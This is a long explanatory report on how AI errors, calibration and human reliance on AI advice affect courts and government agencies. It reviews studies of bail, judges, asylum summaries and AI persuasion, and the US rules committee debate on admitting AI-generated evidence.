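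Other researchers think grading is only part of the cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that grading amplifies errors that would occur anyway, and that the human raters whose preferences help train models often prefer confident answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a mathematical proof that every language model will hallucinate on some input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise responds "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use for legal research. An agency therefore has to decide how many useful answers it is willing to lose to avoid a false one.

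### How readers judge an AI answer

Even a well-calibrated model helps only if the reader learns how uncertain it is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people in the United States. Each participant read a model's answers to 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They saw the model's explanations but not its internal probabilities.

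Those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, scoring 0.75 to 0.78, where guessing would score 0.5. Readers of the ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

In a further experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones. Readers of long explanations scored 0.54, compared with 0.57 for those who saw only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". An official may trust a page of AI-drafted reasons more than a single paragraph, although the extra length isn't evidence that the conclusion is right.

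When the model's wording matched its internal confidence, with "I am not sure" for low-probability answers and "I am sure" for high-probability ones, people judged more accurately how likely it was to be right and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because most participants lacked the knowledge to correct the model even when they recognised a doubtful answer. In an office, someone who sees such a warning needs to look up the answer or ask a colleague who knows the field.

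The experiments used old models, and the participants were not judges or officials. Judges and officials may know more and have more at stake, but they are also subject to automation bias. The finding about length is still a good reason for caution, because current models can easily write long explanations.

### Does a number lend false precision?

Officials could reasonably object to putting a percentage on a finding. "83% likely" looks like a measurement, but it may be just generated text, and a reader might take it to mean the case is proved. Intelligence agencies have faced this question for fifty years. According to the CIA, the US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main series of reports in January 1976.

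Small test samples also make a system's accuracy uncertain. If 72 of 100 test answers are right, the system's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 81%, so the test is too small to distinguish 72% accuracy from 75%.

A finding is still uncertain when the writer leaves out a confidence figure, but readers then have to guess what "possible" or "appears" means, and nobody can later check whether the writer was overconfident. A stated figure can at least be compared with the outcome. Robodebt's notices included no confidence figure and no sign of doubt, so the debts looked certain to the people who received them.

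To avoid false precision, a system should give a range and the reason for it. A finding might read: "The letter probably arrived before 23 March (55–80%). The evidence is weak because it consists of general delivery times, with no record of this letter." An agency should print a model's own percentage only after testing the system on similar cases with known answers. Until then, staff can use the percentage to decide what to check first, if a trial shows that low-confidence answers are wrong more often.

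Probabilities for legal interpretations need more care. If a model gives a 70% chance that a week in hospital is a "good reason" for a late appeal, it may be predicting what most tribunals would decide. That can help someone choose whether to appeal, but a forecast of the tribunal's decision doesn't give the tribunal a reason to decide that way. The tribunal still has to decide what the rule means and give its reasons.

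### When to decline

How sure a system should be before it answers depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose an unchecked wrong citation does ten times as much harm as the work of looking one up. If the chance that the citation is right is *q*, using it unchecked has an expected harm of 10 × (1 − *q*), compared with 1 for looking it up. The system should therefore pass the citation to a person whenever *q* is below 90%. If a wrong citation does only five times as much harm, the threshold is 80%.

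A cautious system can leave people with a lot to check. At a cost ratio of ten to one, Demir found that the best arrangement for most pairs of models sent more than half of the items to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less. Working alone, the most cautious model, Jev, still picked a description in 30% of the items where none was right, and declined 26% of those where the right one was present. An office that adopts a strict threshold therefore needs enough staff to handle the items the system declines, or the staff will start approving them unread.

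A system should also decline to answer, whatever its confidence figure, when it has no source for a factual claim or when the file lacks a document that the rule requires. It is more helpful to say what is missing and what would change the answer, such as a delivery record dated on or after 23 March, than to say only "I don't know". Declining too readily is also a fault. ICD 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

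A tribunal usually has to decide even when the AI system declines to answer. If nobody can establish when a letter arrived, the burden of proof determines who loses, and the tribunal should state in its decision that it relied on that rule. If a model supplied a plausible delivery date instead, the person who lost would not see the real ground of the decision.

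## Do judges and officials notice unsupported reasoning?

A public body that uses AI usually relies on a person to catch the system's mistakes. For example, if a refusal letter mentions savings that appear nowhere in the file, the official who signs it is supposed to notice. To find out whether officials do notice, researchers have to watch what they decide rather than only ask them, because someone affected by automation bias may sincerely believe they checked.

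### Measuring reliance

A high rate of agreement with an AI system doesn't show that people defer to it, since they might have reached the same decisions alone. Experiments therefore compare decisions made with and without the advice, ideally separating the cases where the advice is right from those where it is wrong. Suppose officials decide this share of cases correctly:

| | Without advice | With advice |
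|---|---|---|
| Cases where the advice is right | 70% | 85% |
| Cases where the advice is wrong | 70% | 50% |

Officials' accuracy rises by 15 percentage points when the system's advice is right and falls by 20 when it is wrong. If the system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, officials decide 135 more of those 900 correctly, but 20 more people are wronged in the other 100. The advice helps overall in this example. If the system were right less than about 57% of the time, the officials would do better without it.

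Relying on wrong advice is also different from failing to notice the error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates three things: whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it, and whether it affects what they do. A caseworker might doubt a summary but have no time to check it, or check it and miss the error. Another might reject a correct summary because they distrust AI in general. Most experiments record only the final decision, so researchers can't tell why someone accepted or rejected the advice.

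### Bail recommendations in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with real court cases. At a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person without payment or to require cash bail. Every case had a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the risk score described earlier, but the judge saw it only in randomly chosen cases. The interim data cover 1,891 cases.

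| | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail required when PSA recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail required when PSA recommended against it | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail required overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge's decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when the judge could see it and almost 70% of the time when the judge couldn't. Showing it raised agreement by about six points, so deference can't explain most of the agreement. It also shifted cash bail towards people with higher risk scores on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), without changing how many people had to pay.

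It is hard to measure whether this improved the decisions, because when a judge requires cash bail, nobody learns how that person would have behaved if released without it. Random assignment gets around this problem because both groups of cases should contain about the same share of people who would behave well. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases, and the judge releases 600 people who behave well without payment in one group and 620 in the other. Then about 20 fewer people had to pay unnecessarily in the second group, though nobody can identify them. Ben-Michael and colleagues used this method and found that the recommendations did not change the judge's rate of mistakes.

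Following PSA every time would have led to more mistakes, mostly by requiring cash bail from people who would have committed no crime, so the judge was right not to defer to it. A language model deciding the cases alone also did worse than the judge, though models have improved a lot since 2024. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but some signs that PSA made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for men PSA rated as risky.

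Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reach a similar conclusion in their review of research on risk scores, most of it American. The scores have had modest effects at most, and the evidence does not suggest that judges rely on them too much. In one laboratory study, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. Another study found that such advice lost influence over time.

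A judge who overrides an algorithm's score hasn't necessarily spotted an error in it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they noticed aggravating circumstances it had no data on. Others did worse, and were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, a poor predictor of misconduct. In a study of sentencing in Virginia, when judges departed from the algorithm's advice, Black defendants tended to get longer sentences.

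These findings may not apply to text written by a language model. A judge who sees a "high risk" rating can weigh it against their own impression of the defendant. A drafted paragraph also supplies facts and law, and the judge may have no prior view of whether it describes page 34 of a transcript accurately.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

The largest experiment with real judges and a language model took place in Pakistan's trial courts. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026) built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, with the country's judicial academy. For each question, JudgeGPT searches 128,292 judgments and 943 statutes by keyword and gives the model the ten best passages. Its answers cite these passages in footnotes, which a judge can open to read the source.

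About half of Pakistan's trial judges took part, 1,559 people from 118 district courts. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups:

| | Tool and specific training | Tool and general course | General course only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 1,197 | 180 | 182 |
| Access to JudgeGPT | Yes | Yes | No |
| Extra logins per judge, compared with no access | 56 | 10 | – |
| Extra prompts per judge, compared with no access | 212 | 25 | – |

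The general course covered technology and law. The specific training was six 90-minute evening classes over three weeks, with practical assignments. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT, and learned to check its answers against the sources. Judges given access without this training used it much less.

Court records list resolved cases by district, so the researchers could not compare output judge by judge. Instead, they compared districts by the share of judges who had joined the first wave of specific training, in March 2024. A district with the median share, about 20%, resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year than it would have with no such judges, or 6.3% of the average district's 29,200 cases. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, which could be due to chance.

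The 6.3% figure is less certain than the results for individual judges. It isn't based on a comparison of the three groups, because the court data end before the two groups on the general course started in February 2025. The share of trained judges in a district also depended partly on how many judges there had volunteered, which wasn't random. Districts with high and low shares looked similar before the training, though, which supports the result.

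The effect is surprisingly large, though. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole increase, and they normally handled a fifth of the cases, each of them resolved about 32% more cases. Yet judges with the specific training logged in only about 60 times in the first 40 weeks, or once or twice a week, so something else may explain part of the increase. The researchers also built the tool, and one of them taught the courses, so it would be valuable for independent researchers to repeat the study.

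### Did the judges cite real law?

Mehmood and colleagues do not report checking whether the authorities cited in the judges' opinions existed or supported the statements they were cited for. Instead, they assessed quality by counting references to statutes and precedents, measuring length and readability, and having a language model compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the training. The model chose the later opinion as better about 59% of the time for judges with the tool and specific training, compared with 42% for those without the tool, though this difference could be due to chance. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choice 71% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other.

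None of these measures is likely to catch an invented precedent. Such a precedent would raise the reference count and could make the reasoning look stronger to anyone who compared the two texts without looking up the case. The judges also submitted the opinions as part of their course, so they may have chosen their better ones.

The appeal rate is a weak check on errors. It depends on the losing side noticing the error, and that side may be unable to afford an appeal or may have lost for a different reason. Only about 19 of every 1,000 resolved cases led to an appeal. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 decisions by trained judges cited a false authority, and one losing party in ten noticed and appealed because of it. In a district where trained judges made a fifth of the decisions, appeals would rise by 0.2 per 1,000. The researchers measured a fall of about that size and could not clearly distinguish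 it from no change. These appeals also stay within the trial courts, and it may take years to learn how often the High Courts reverse the decisions.

The chat records show more directly how the judges used JudgeGPT. In nearly 60% of prompts, they asked it to explain law, procedure or legal concepts. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided the point and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge asked it to assess what the right decision was, supply the reasoning, or write an opinion or order from little information. The judges might have checked those answers carefully, but counts of logins and prompts don't show whether they opened any footnotes.

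The specific training did change what judges asked the tool to do. They used it more for improving and summarising text, and less for open legal questions, than judges who had the tool and the general course. The teachers had warned that open legal questions were especially likely to produce hallucinations, so this change probably reduced the number of invented authorities, though the study doesn't measure that.

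### Asylum summaries

Summaries can be wrong too, as the UK Home Office found when it tested a tool for asylum caseworkers in 2024. The tool uses a language model to summarise interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that 60 caseworkers had the tool and 15 did not in the first eight-week phase. In the second phase, 45 had it and 15 did not. Across both phases, caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

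Caseworkers with the tool spent 23 minutes (32%) less on each transcript. Quality assessors reviewed a sample of decisions and approved a similar proportion from caseworkers with and without the tool. The Home Office concluded that the tool neither helped nor harmed the quality of decisions.

But technical specialists had checked every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed the 9% they found inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without the tool. This was a reasonable way to protect applicants in a live system, but it means the pilot can't show whether caseworkers would have noticed the faulty summaries. Without these checks, about one summary in eleven would reach a caseworker with an error or a gap.

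Checking the summaries would also have been slow. The designers wanted to keep the pilot simple, so the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. A caseworker had to search the transcript to confirm that an applicant gave a certain date, and some said this took up most of the time the summaries saved.

None of the 11 people interviewed after the second phase thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because people are poor judges of what influences them. Only 26 people answered the survey after the first phase, and 23% of them (about six caseworkers) said they were not fully confident in the summaries, although the specialists had already removed the faulty ones.

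Byline Times (2025) cites a report by the news outlet Context that half of the pilot's caseworkers complained of incorrect information from the tool. The official evaluation does not include this figure. If the figure is right, either the specialists missed errors or the caseworkers had a stricter definition of an error.

In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister responsible, Norris (2026), said that caseworkers cannot use the tool to decide a claim because it is only an aid. But a caseworker who reads a summary instead of rereading the transcript is relying on the summary for the facts. If it leaves out the applicant's account of an arrest, the caseworker may write a decision entirely in their own words that rejects the claim for lack of evidence of persecution.

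### What people do with wrong advice

Experiments outside government can give people wrong advice without putting real asylum claims at risk. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans with no special expertise to grant or deny parole. The profiles came from real criminal records, with race and sex altered so that neither was linked to reoffending. Each person made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart supposedly showing how biased the AI was.

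The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made exactly half of them wrong, so anyone who ignored the advice would have agreed with it about 50% of the time. People agreed with it 58.9% of the time, as they would if they followed it blindly in about 18% of cases and ignored it in the rest. With the charts, agreement fell to 56.6%, but the drop was small enough that it could be due to chance. Accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout.

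Daish and colleagues also report that the charts made decisions fairer, because each person's accuracy differed less between men and women, and between Black and white candidates. This is doubtful because the number of decisions varied, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Someone equally accurate for men and women would show an average gap of about 28 percentage points by chance after 8 decisions, 20 after 16, and 14 after 32. The researchers found gaps between men and women of 24, 17 and 11 points. They had concluded from a simulation beforehand that the different numbers of decisions would not matter, but an experiment with equal numbers would be more convincing.

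These charts described bias in the AI but did not include the reasons for its recommendation. Written reasons can make matters worse. Blanchard and colleagues describe a large experiment in which explanations made people more likely to rely on a language model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People also judged answers with explanations to be better and asked fewer follow-up questions.

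One review covers 18 studies of people using AI to complete a task. The reviewers looked for evidence on advisers that speak for an organisation, such as an agency's chatbot, but found little direct research and drew mostly on similar situations. In one study of 77 people, researchers planted plausible falsehoods in a model's answers. The participants who relied on the model most tended to paste whole paragraphs and skip reading the task first. In another study, people choosing a car with AI search sometimes got wrong information. They found AI search more satisfying than ordinary search even when it led to less accurate decisions, so an agency can't use staff satisfaction to judge whether a tool helps staff decide correctly.

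People can also fail to benefit from a system that is usually right. In a study of 1,298 members of the public, language models tested alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used their usual sources.

| Evidence | Who made the decisions | Officials at work? | Did they face advice known to be wrong? |
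|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | A judge at bail hearings | Yes | No, only overall error rates were compared |
| Mehmood and colleagues | 1,559 trial judges | Yes | No |
| Home Office | Up to 60 asylum caseworkers at a time | Yes | No, specialists removed it |
| Daish and colleagues | 48 members of the public | No | Yes, in half of the cases |
| Studies reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues | Mostly members of the public, plus students and consultants | No | Yes, in most studies |

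The studies that measure how often people catch wrong advice did not test officials. Real cases, such as the West Midlands Police case, show that experienced officials can miss AI errors, but not how often they do. An agency could measure this safely with closed files. For example, the Home Office could give caseworkers closed files with the faulty summaries left in and count how many they notice.

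### How persuasive AI can be

Officials may find wrong advice harder to resist if it is well argued. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. In four experiments covering 18,978 conversations, members of the public rated a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again.

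The debaters had researched the topics in advance and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI moved it by about 13. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information in its replies. They averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and arrived almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

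The ratings show that people changed their minds, but not whether the AI's claims were true. A false claim that nobody checks can persuade as well as a true one. A long reply full of specific facts is harder to check than a short one, and it may also seem more convincing, as Steyvers and colleagues found with longer explanations.

The results don't transfer directly to a courtroom. The AI in these conversations was instructed to persuade, unlike an agency's summary tool. A judge also usually hears from both sides and can look at the file. A closer comparison is a case where one party uses AI to write submissions and the other can't answer them as fully.

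### Is a brief human review worth anything?

The public seems to value a human's involvement whether or not it is thorough. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants assessed sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. The decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Participants saw the algorithm's decisions as less fair than the human's, but the gap disappeared when a human had the final say.

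It disappeared even when the judge did very little. ACLE, a research centre that hosted a seminar on an earlier version of the work, explains that some participants were told the judge's review was thorough and others that it was brief. It disappeared completely among white and conservative participants but only partially among Black liberals.

Courts care whether people accept their decisions, and people may be more willing to do so if they think the procedure is fair. But if a human reviewer approves whatever the algorithm recommends, the review makes the procedure look fairer without changing the decision. Chen and colleagues call this risk "human-washing".

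The finding also means that agencies may face little public pressure to review decisions properly. A brief review costs less than a thorough one and earns the same approval. An agency that adds a reviewer and sees fewer complaints therefore can't conclude that the reviewer is catching errors. It would have to check how often the reviewer changes a decision and whether those changes are right.

### Which remedies help?

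The simplest remedy is a notice that AI can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues found weak and mixed evidence that such notices work. In one trial, ChatGPT's standard warning did not change how often medical students took its diagnostic advice. In another study, a message about AI's unreliability made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of specific false claims.

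The Pakistan experiment shows that training can steer judges away from riskier questions, but it doesn't show that training helps them spot wrong answers. Telling people about a system's particular weaknesses looks more promising. In one study, people who read about where an AI tended to fail caught more of its errors in three kinds of task. A tribunal could, for example, warn its staff that a tool often quotes repealed versions of the time limit.

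Showing source passages is among the better-supported measures. In the experiment where explanations increased reliance on wrong answers, source citations reduced that reliance, probably because they made checking easier. The Home Office also tested a search tool for its policy notes on asylum seekers' home countries. The tool gave references and required caseworkers to open the full note, and it still saved 37 minutes per case. Readers still have to compare the passage with the conclusion drawn from it.

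Some designs make people think before they accept advice, for instance by asking for their own answer first. Blanchard and colleagues list a 2021 study of nutrition decisions that found such designs can reduce reliance on wrong suggestions. The approach would suit a bail hearing, where the judge could note a provisional decision before seeing the score. It suits summaries less well, because a caseworker who reads the whole transcript first loses most of the time the summary was meant to save.

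Making people more cautious can also lead them to reject good advice. An experiment with 400 people tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that left the reader to work out the answer. Each reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some settings, but they generally did not help people tell right advice from wrong. Some participants became more confident after a poor choice.

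**Personal accountability.** None of the 18 studies in the review varied whether people had to answer for their decisions, but experience in the courts suggests that accountability alone isn't enough. Lawyers know they can be penalized for false citations, yet invented cases still reach judges. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that this happens when checking is optional, burdensome or easy to skip. People also need the time and the means to check. A caseworker who is personally responsible for a summary without page references still has to search 50 pages to confirm one date.

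## When should a court admit AI output as evidence?

Unlike a busy caseworker, a trial judge can exclude evidence that is too unreliable, so nobody has to notice its faults later. American law requires judges to test the reliability of expert witnesses' opinions in this way. It is much less clear what test applies when a party offers AI output without an expert.

### The test for experts and the gap beside it

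The modern test comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court told trial judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. A judge can ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, what standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. A 1999 ruling extended the duty to non-scientific expert testimony, such as accounting.

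Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the test. The party offering an expert must show that, more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury;
- the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

An expert whose testimony is admitted can still be cross-examined. The other side might ask why the expert ignored certain records, or whether a different assumption would reverse the conclusion.

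Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, was written for human witnesses. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) explains why this is a problem for AI output, writing on behalf of the committee of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the evidence rules. Rule 702 applies if an expert uses AI to reach an opinion. It does not clearly apply if a party submits the output directly, or through someone who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and does not know how it works.

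The party offering such output must still authenticate it by showing that it is what the party claims. For a process or system, Rule 901(b)(9) suggests evidence that describes it and shows that it "produces an accurate result". The standard of proof is low, since the party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the output authentic. A judge who thinks a program is probably inaccurate could therefore find its output authenticated, because a reasonable jury might disagree. Under Rule 702, the judge would have to exclude the output because of the same doubt. Rule 902(13) also allows a written certificate to replace the authenticating witness.

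### An accounting report that nobody can explain

Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom* gives the example of a fraud trial in which the defence offers an accounting report that contradicts the government's theory. An AI system trained on millions of financial records produced the report. Suppose the defendant managed a small building firm's accounts, and prosecutors say that 400 payments to suppliers were really personal spending. The report classifies 380 of them as "consistent with normal business". The only witness is a technician who uploaded the firm's ledgers and printed the result.

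The technician might authenticate the report by describing those steps and saying that the program has worked well for other clients, but Rule 702's requirements would be much harder to meet.

Jurors can't easily assess 400 payments themselves, so a good analysis would help them. But they might take "consistent with normal business" to mean "honest", when a payment can also look normal because someone disguised it well.

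**Sufficient data.** The program read only the ledgers, which the defendant kept. If the defendant recorded a holiday as "timber", the program had no invoice or delivery note to check the entry against. Training data from large retailers may also fail to show what is normal for a small builder.

**A reliable method.** The judge needs to know how often the program makes the mistake that matters in the case. Suppose the vendor tested the program on 10,000 payments, of which 100 were fraudulent. It missed 95 of the frauds and wrongly flagged 5 honest payments, so it was right 99% of the time. The technician could truthfully quote that figure. But if all 400 disputed payments were fraudulent, a program that misses 95% of frauds would still classify about 380 of them as normal, as this report does.

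**Reliable application.** The technician may not know whether the vendor tested the version of the program used here, whether the program read the ledgers correctly, or whether a second run would give the same answer. The wording of any instructions given to the program could also have affected the result.

An accountant could make some of this evidence admissible by comparing a sample of the payments with invoices and bank records, explaining the program's error rates and answering questions under oath. The program's own explanation would not be an adequate substitute, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what determined its answer.

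### Rule 707, from publication to further study

The committee proposed a new Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's four requirements to machine output offered without an expert, if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony from a person. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Department of Justice (DOJ) dissenting. The public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026.

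Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers' Scrutiny* (2026) reports that lawyers were sceptical of the draft rule at the first of two hearings. Written comments were more evenly divided. Of the 59 the committee had received by the deadline, three supported the draft as it stood, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. A narrow majority therefore wanted some version of the rule, though people who write to a rules committee are not a representative sample of lawyers.

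On 7 May 2026 the committee considered three ways to revise the draft:

| Version | To satisfy the judge that the output is reliable | At trial |
|---|---|---|
| One | An expert is required | No expert required |
| Two | An expert is ordinarily required, but other proof can suffice in exceptional circumstances | No expert required |
| Three | An expert is required | An expert must be available for cross-examination |

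Members preferred Version Two. In exceptional circumstances, it would let a party rely on proof such as convincing validation studies that show a low error rate. It would also require the party to give the other side reasonable notice. Version Two would exempt facts that a court can accept without proof, such as a distance measured on Google Maps.

In a draft note to accompany this version, the committee says judges should consider whether the training data represent the people or events in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output. They should also consider whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access to the system. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the output, but might admit it if an expert describes the system's training and shows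 that it rarely errs.

That exception responds to a real difficulty. In Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*, Judge Richard Sullivan, then a committee member, observes that there may be no witness who can explain how a machine learns, and that this "doesn't mean it's not reliable". Good test results can show that a system is usually right even if it is unclear how it works. They help with an individual case only if the tests resemble that case, and the tests behind the accounting report's 99% figure did not.

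The committee decided unanimously to discuss the revised draft with technical experts and practising lawyers in the autumn, and Furman reported this to the committee's parent body for its June meeting. The committee did not adopt the draft or publish it for further comment.

### Is a new rule needed?

Supporters think the gap gives parties a way around Rule 702. A party whose expert would struggle under questioning could submit the software's conclusion without calling the expert. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that defenders already see AI evidence offered without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also thought the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases.

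DOJ, whose prosecutors would have to meet the new requirements, replied that the problem has not yet come up in court. It also argued that judges can already demand an expert under their general power to control how parties present evidence. They can, but a judge who doesn't see the problem doesn't have to. A rule would require the inquiry, and the losing party could appeal if the judge skipped it.

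LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because existing expert rules already cover sophisticated computer analysis. That objection is right when an expert presents the analysis, but it doesn't address the committee's concern about a technician who offers a printout and no opinion.

A stronger complaint was that the 2025 draft was too broad. It covered all "machine-generated" evidence except the output of "simple scientific instruments". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that litigates for free-market causes, pointed out that an ordinary computer printout is machine-generated. The committee replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and took its definition from a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or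 decisions for objectives set by people.

The new wording still leaves hard cases. Cellebrite's software can copy the contents of a phone, and such a copy needs little expert explanation. If software then analyses the messages and names the owner's key contacts, it is making an inference that an investigator would have to defend. Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who advised the committee, wanted the rule to depend on this difference. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports her suggestion that the rule cover "computer-generated conclusions". That phrase fits the purpose better than a general definition of AI, because old-fashioned software can also produce an unreliable conclusion, as Robodebt's averaging did with simple arithmetic.

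Some critics feared that the rule would do the opposite of what was intended. The Washington Legal Foundation argued that it would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence, and other comments warned that it would allow AI evidence without an expert. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this". Roth is right about the law, because adding requirements can't make the same evidence easier to admit. Lawyers might still read a rule about evidence "without an expert" as an invitation to offer it. Version Two reduces that risk by making an expert the normal way to satisfy the judge, but the jury may still receive the output with nobody available to answer questions about it.

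The committee recognised this problem and suggested that judges tell juries not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. General warnings like this have had weak and mixed effects in experiments, so the instruction would be a poor replacement for cross-examination. An opposing party with access to the system could do more by showing that it gave a different answer on a second run.

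Another disagreement was over whether AI output should have its own standards. In testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), one witness argued that judges should not have to translate vocabulary meant for human experts "into the world of machines, models and algorithms". Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals as its Reporter, feared that separate standards would cause confusion. For example, an accountant who relied on an AI analysis might have to satisfy one test for the analysis and another for the opinion based on it.

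The national association of criminal defence lawyers, NACDL (2026), disagreed with the federal defenders. It welcomed the committee's interest but asked it to pause because the technology was changing quickly. Waiting would help the committee write a better definition, but courts would have no clear test for unexplained AI evidence in the meantime.

### What came of the October session

The committee scheduled its session with experts and lawyers for 15 October 2026. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says the session's purpose was to decide whether the AI drafts were necessary and, if so, how to make them workable. The discussion does not appear to have brought a rule any closer. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace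 of rulemaking and the definition of AI are holding up the effort, and that officials are "inching toward mothballing" it.

Even if the committee agreed on a rule quickly, the rule would take years to come into effect. Furman told the committee in May that a rule published for comment that summer would take effect in December 2028 at the earliest. The committee did not publish one that summer, so any new rule will take effect later than that.

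Rule 707 would also not apply to many official decisions. The federal evidence rules generally don't apply at bail hearings or sentencing, so a risk score like the one in *Loomis* would not have to meet Rule 707's standard. Agencies deciding benefit claims usually follow looser rules of evidence, so a claimant challenging an unexplained AI finding has to rely mainly on the agency's duties to give reasons and to base its decisions on evidence.

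### Changing the authentication rule

Another proposal would abolish Rule 901(b)(9), the rule on authenticating a process. The rule requires an "accurate result", which confuses whether an item is genuine with whether it is reliable. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, the Reporter acknowledged this confusion but warned that abolishing the rule could make it harder to authenticate simple machine records. The revised Rule 707 would keep the authentication rule but make clear that satisfying it is not enough for admission. AI output that passed the stricter reliability test would automatically pass the authentication test.

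The accounting report openly comes from AI, whereas a deepfake is an AI-made video or recording that someone presents as real. At present, a witness can usually authenticate a video by recognising the people in it. But a friend of the defendant might honestly recognise the defendant's face in a fake.

Under a draft Rule 901(c), the party challenging a video would first need to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated it. The party offering the video would then have to prove that it was more likely than not authentic. DOJ asked how anyone could meet the first requirement if a fake is undetectable. The Reporter answered that there may be other clues, such as the device the file came from.

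The case for acting now is weaker for deepfakes. Only 15 of the 931 federal trial judges who answered a survey had encountered a deepfake challenge. That figure may undercount deepfakes, because a successful one might never be challenged. The day after the October session, International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta about the difficulty courts may face. The committee had planned to keep a finished draft ready in case the problem grew, which seems sensible given how long a new rule takes.

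### Treating AI output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would close the gap differently, by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI (abstract reproduced in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*). Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts. A police officer generally could not testify that a neighbour identified the defendant as the culprit, because that would be hearsay, but no evidence rule squarely stops the officer from testifying that ChatGPT did.

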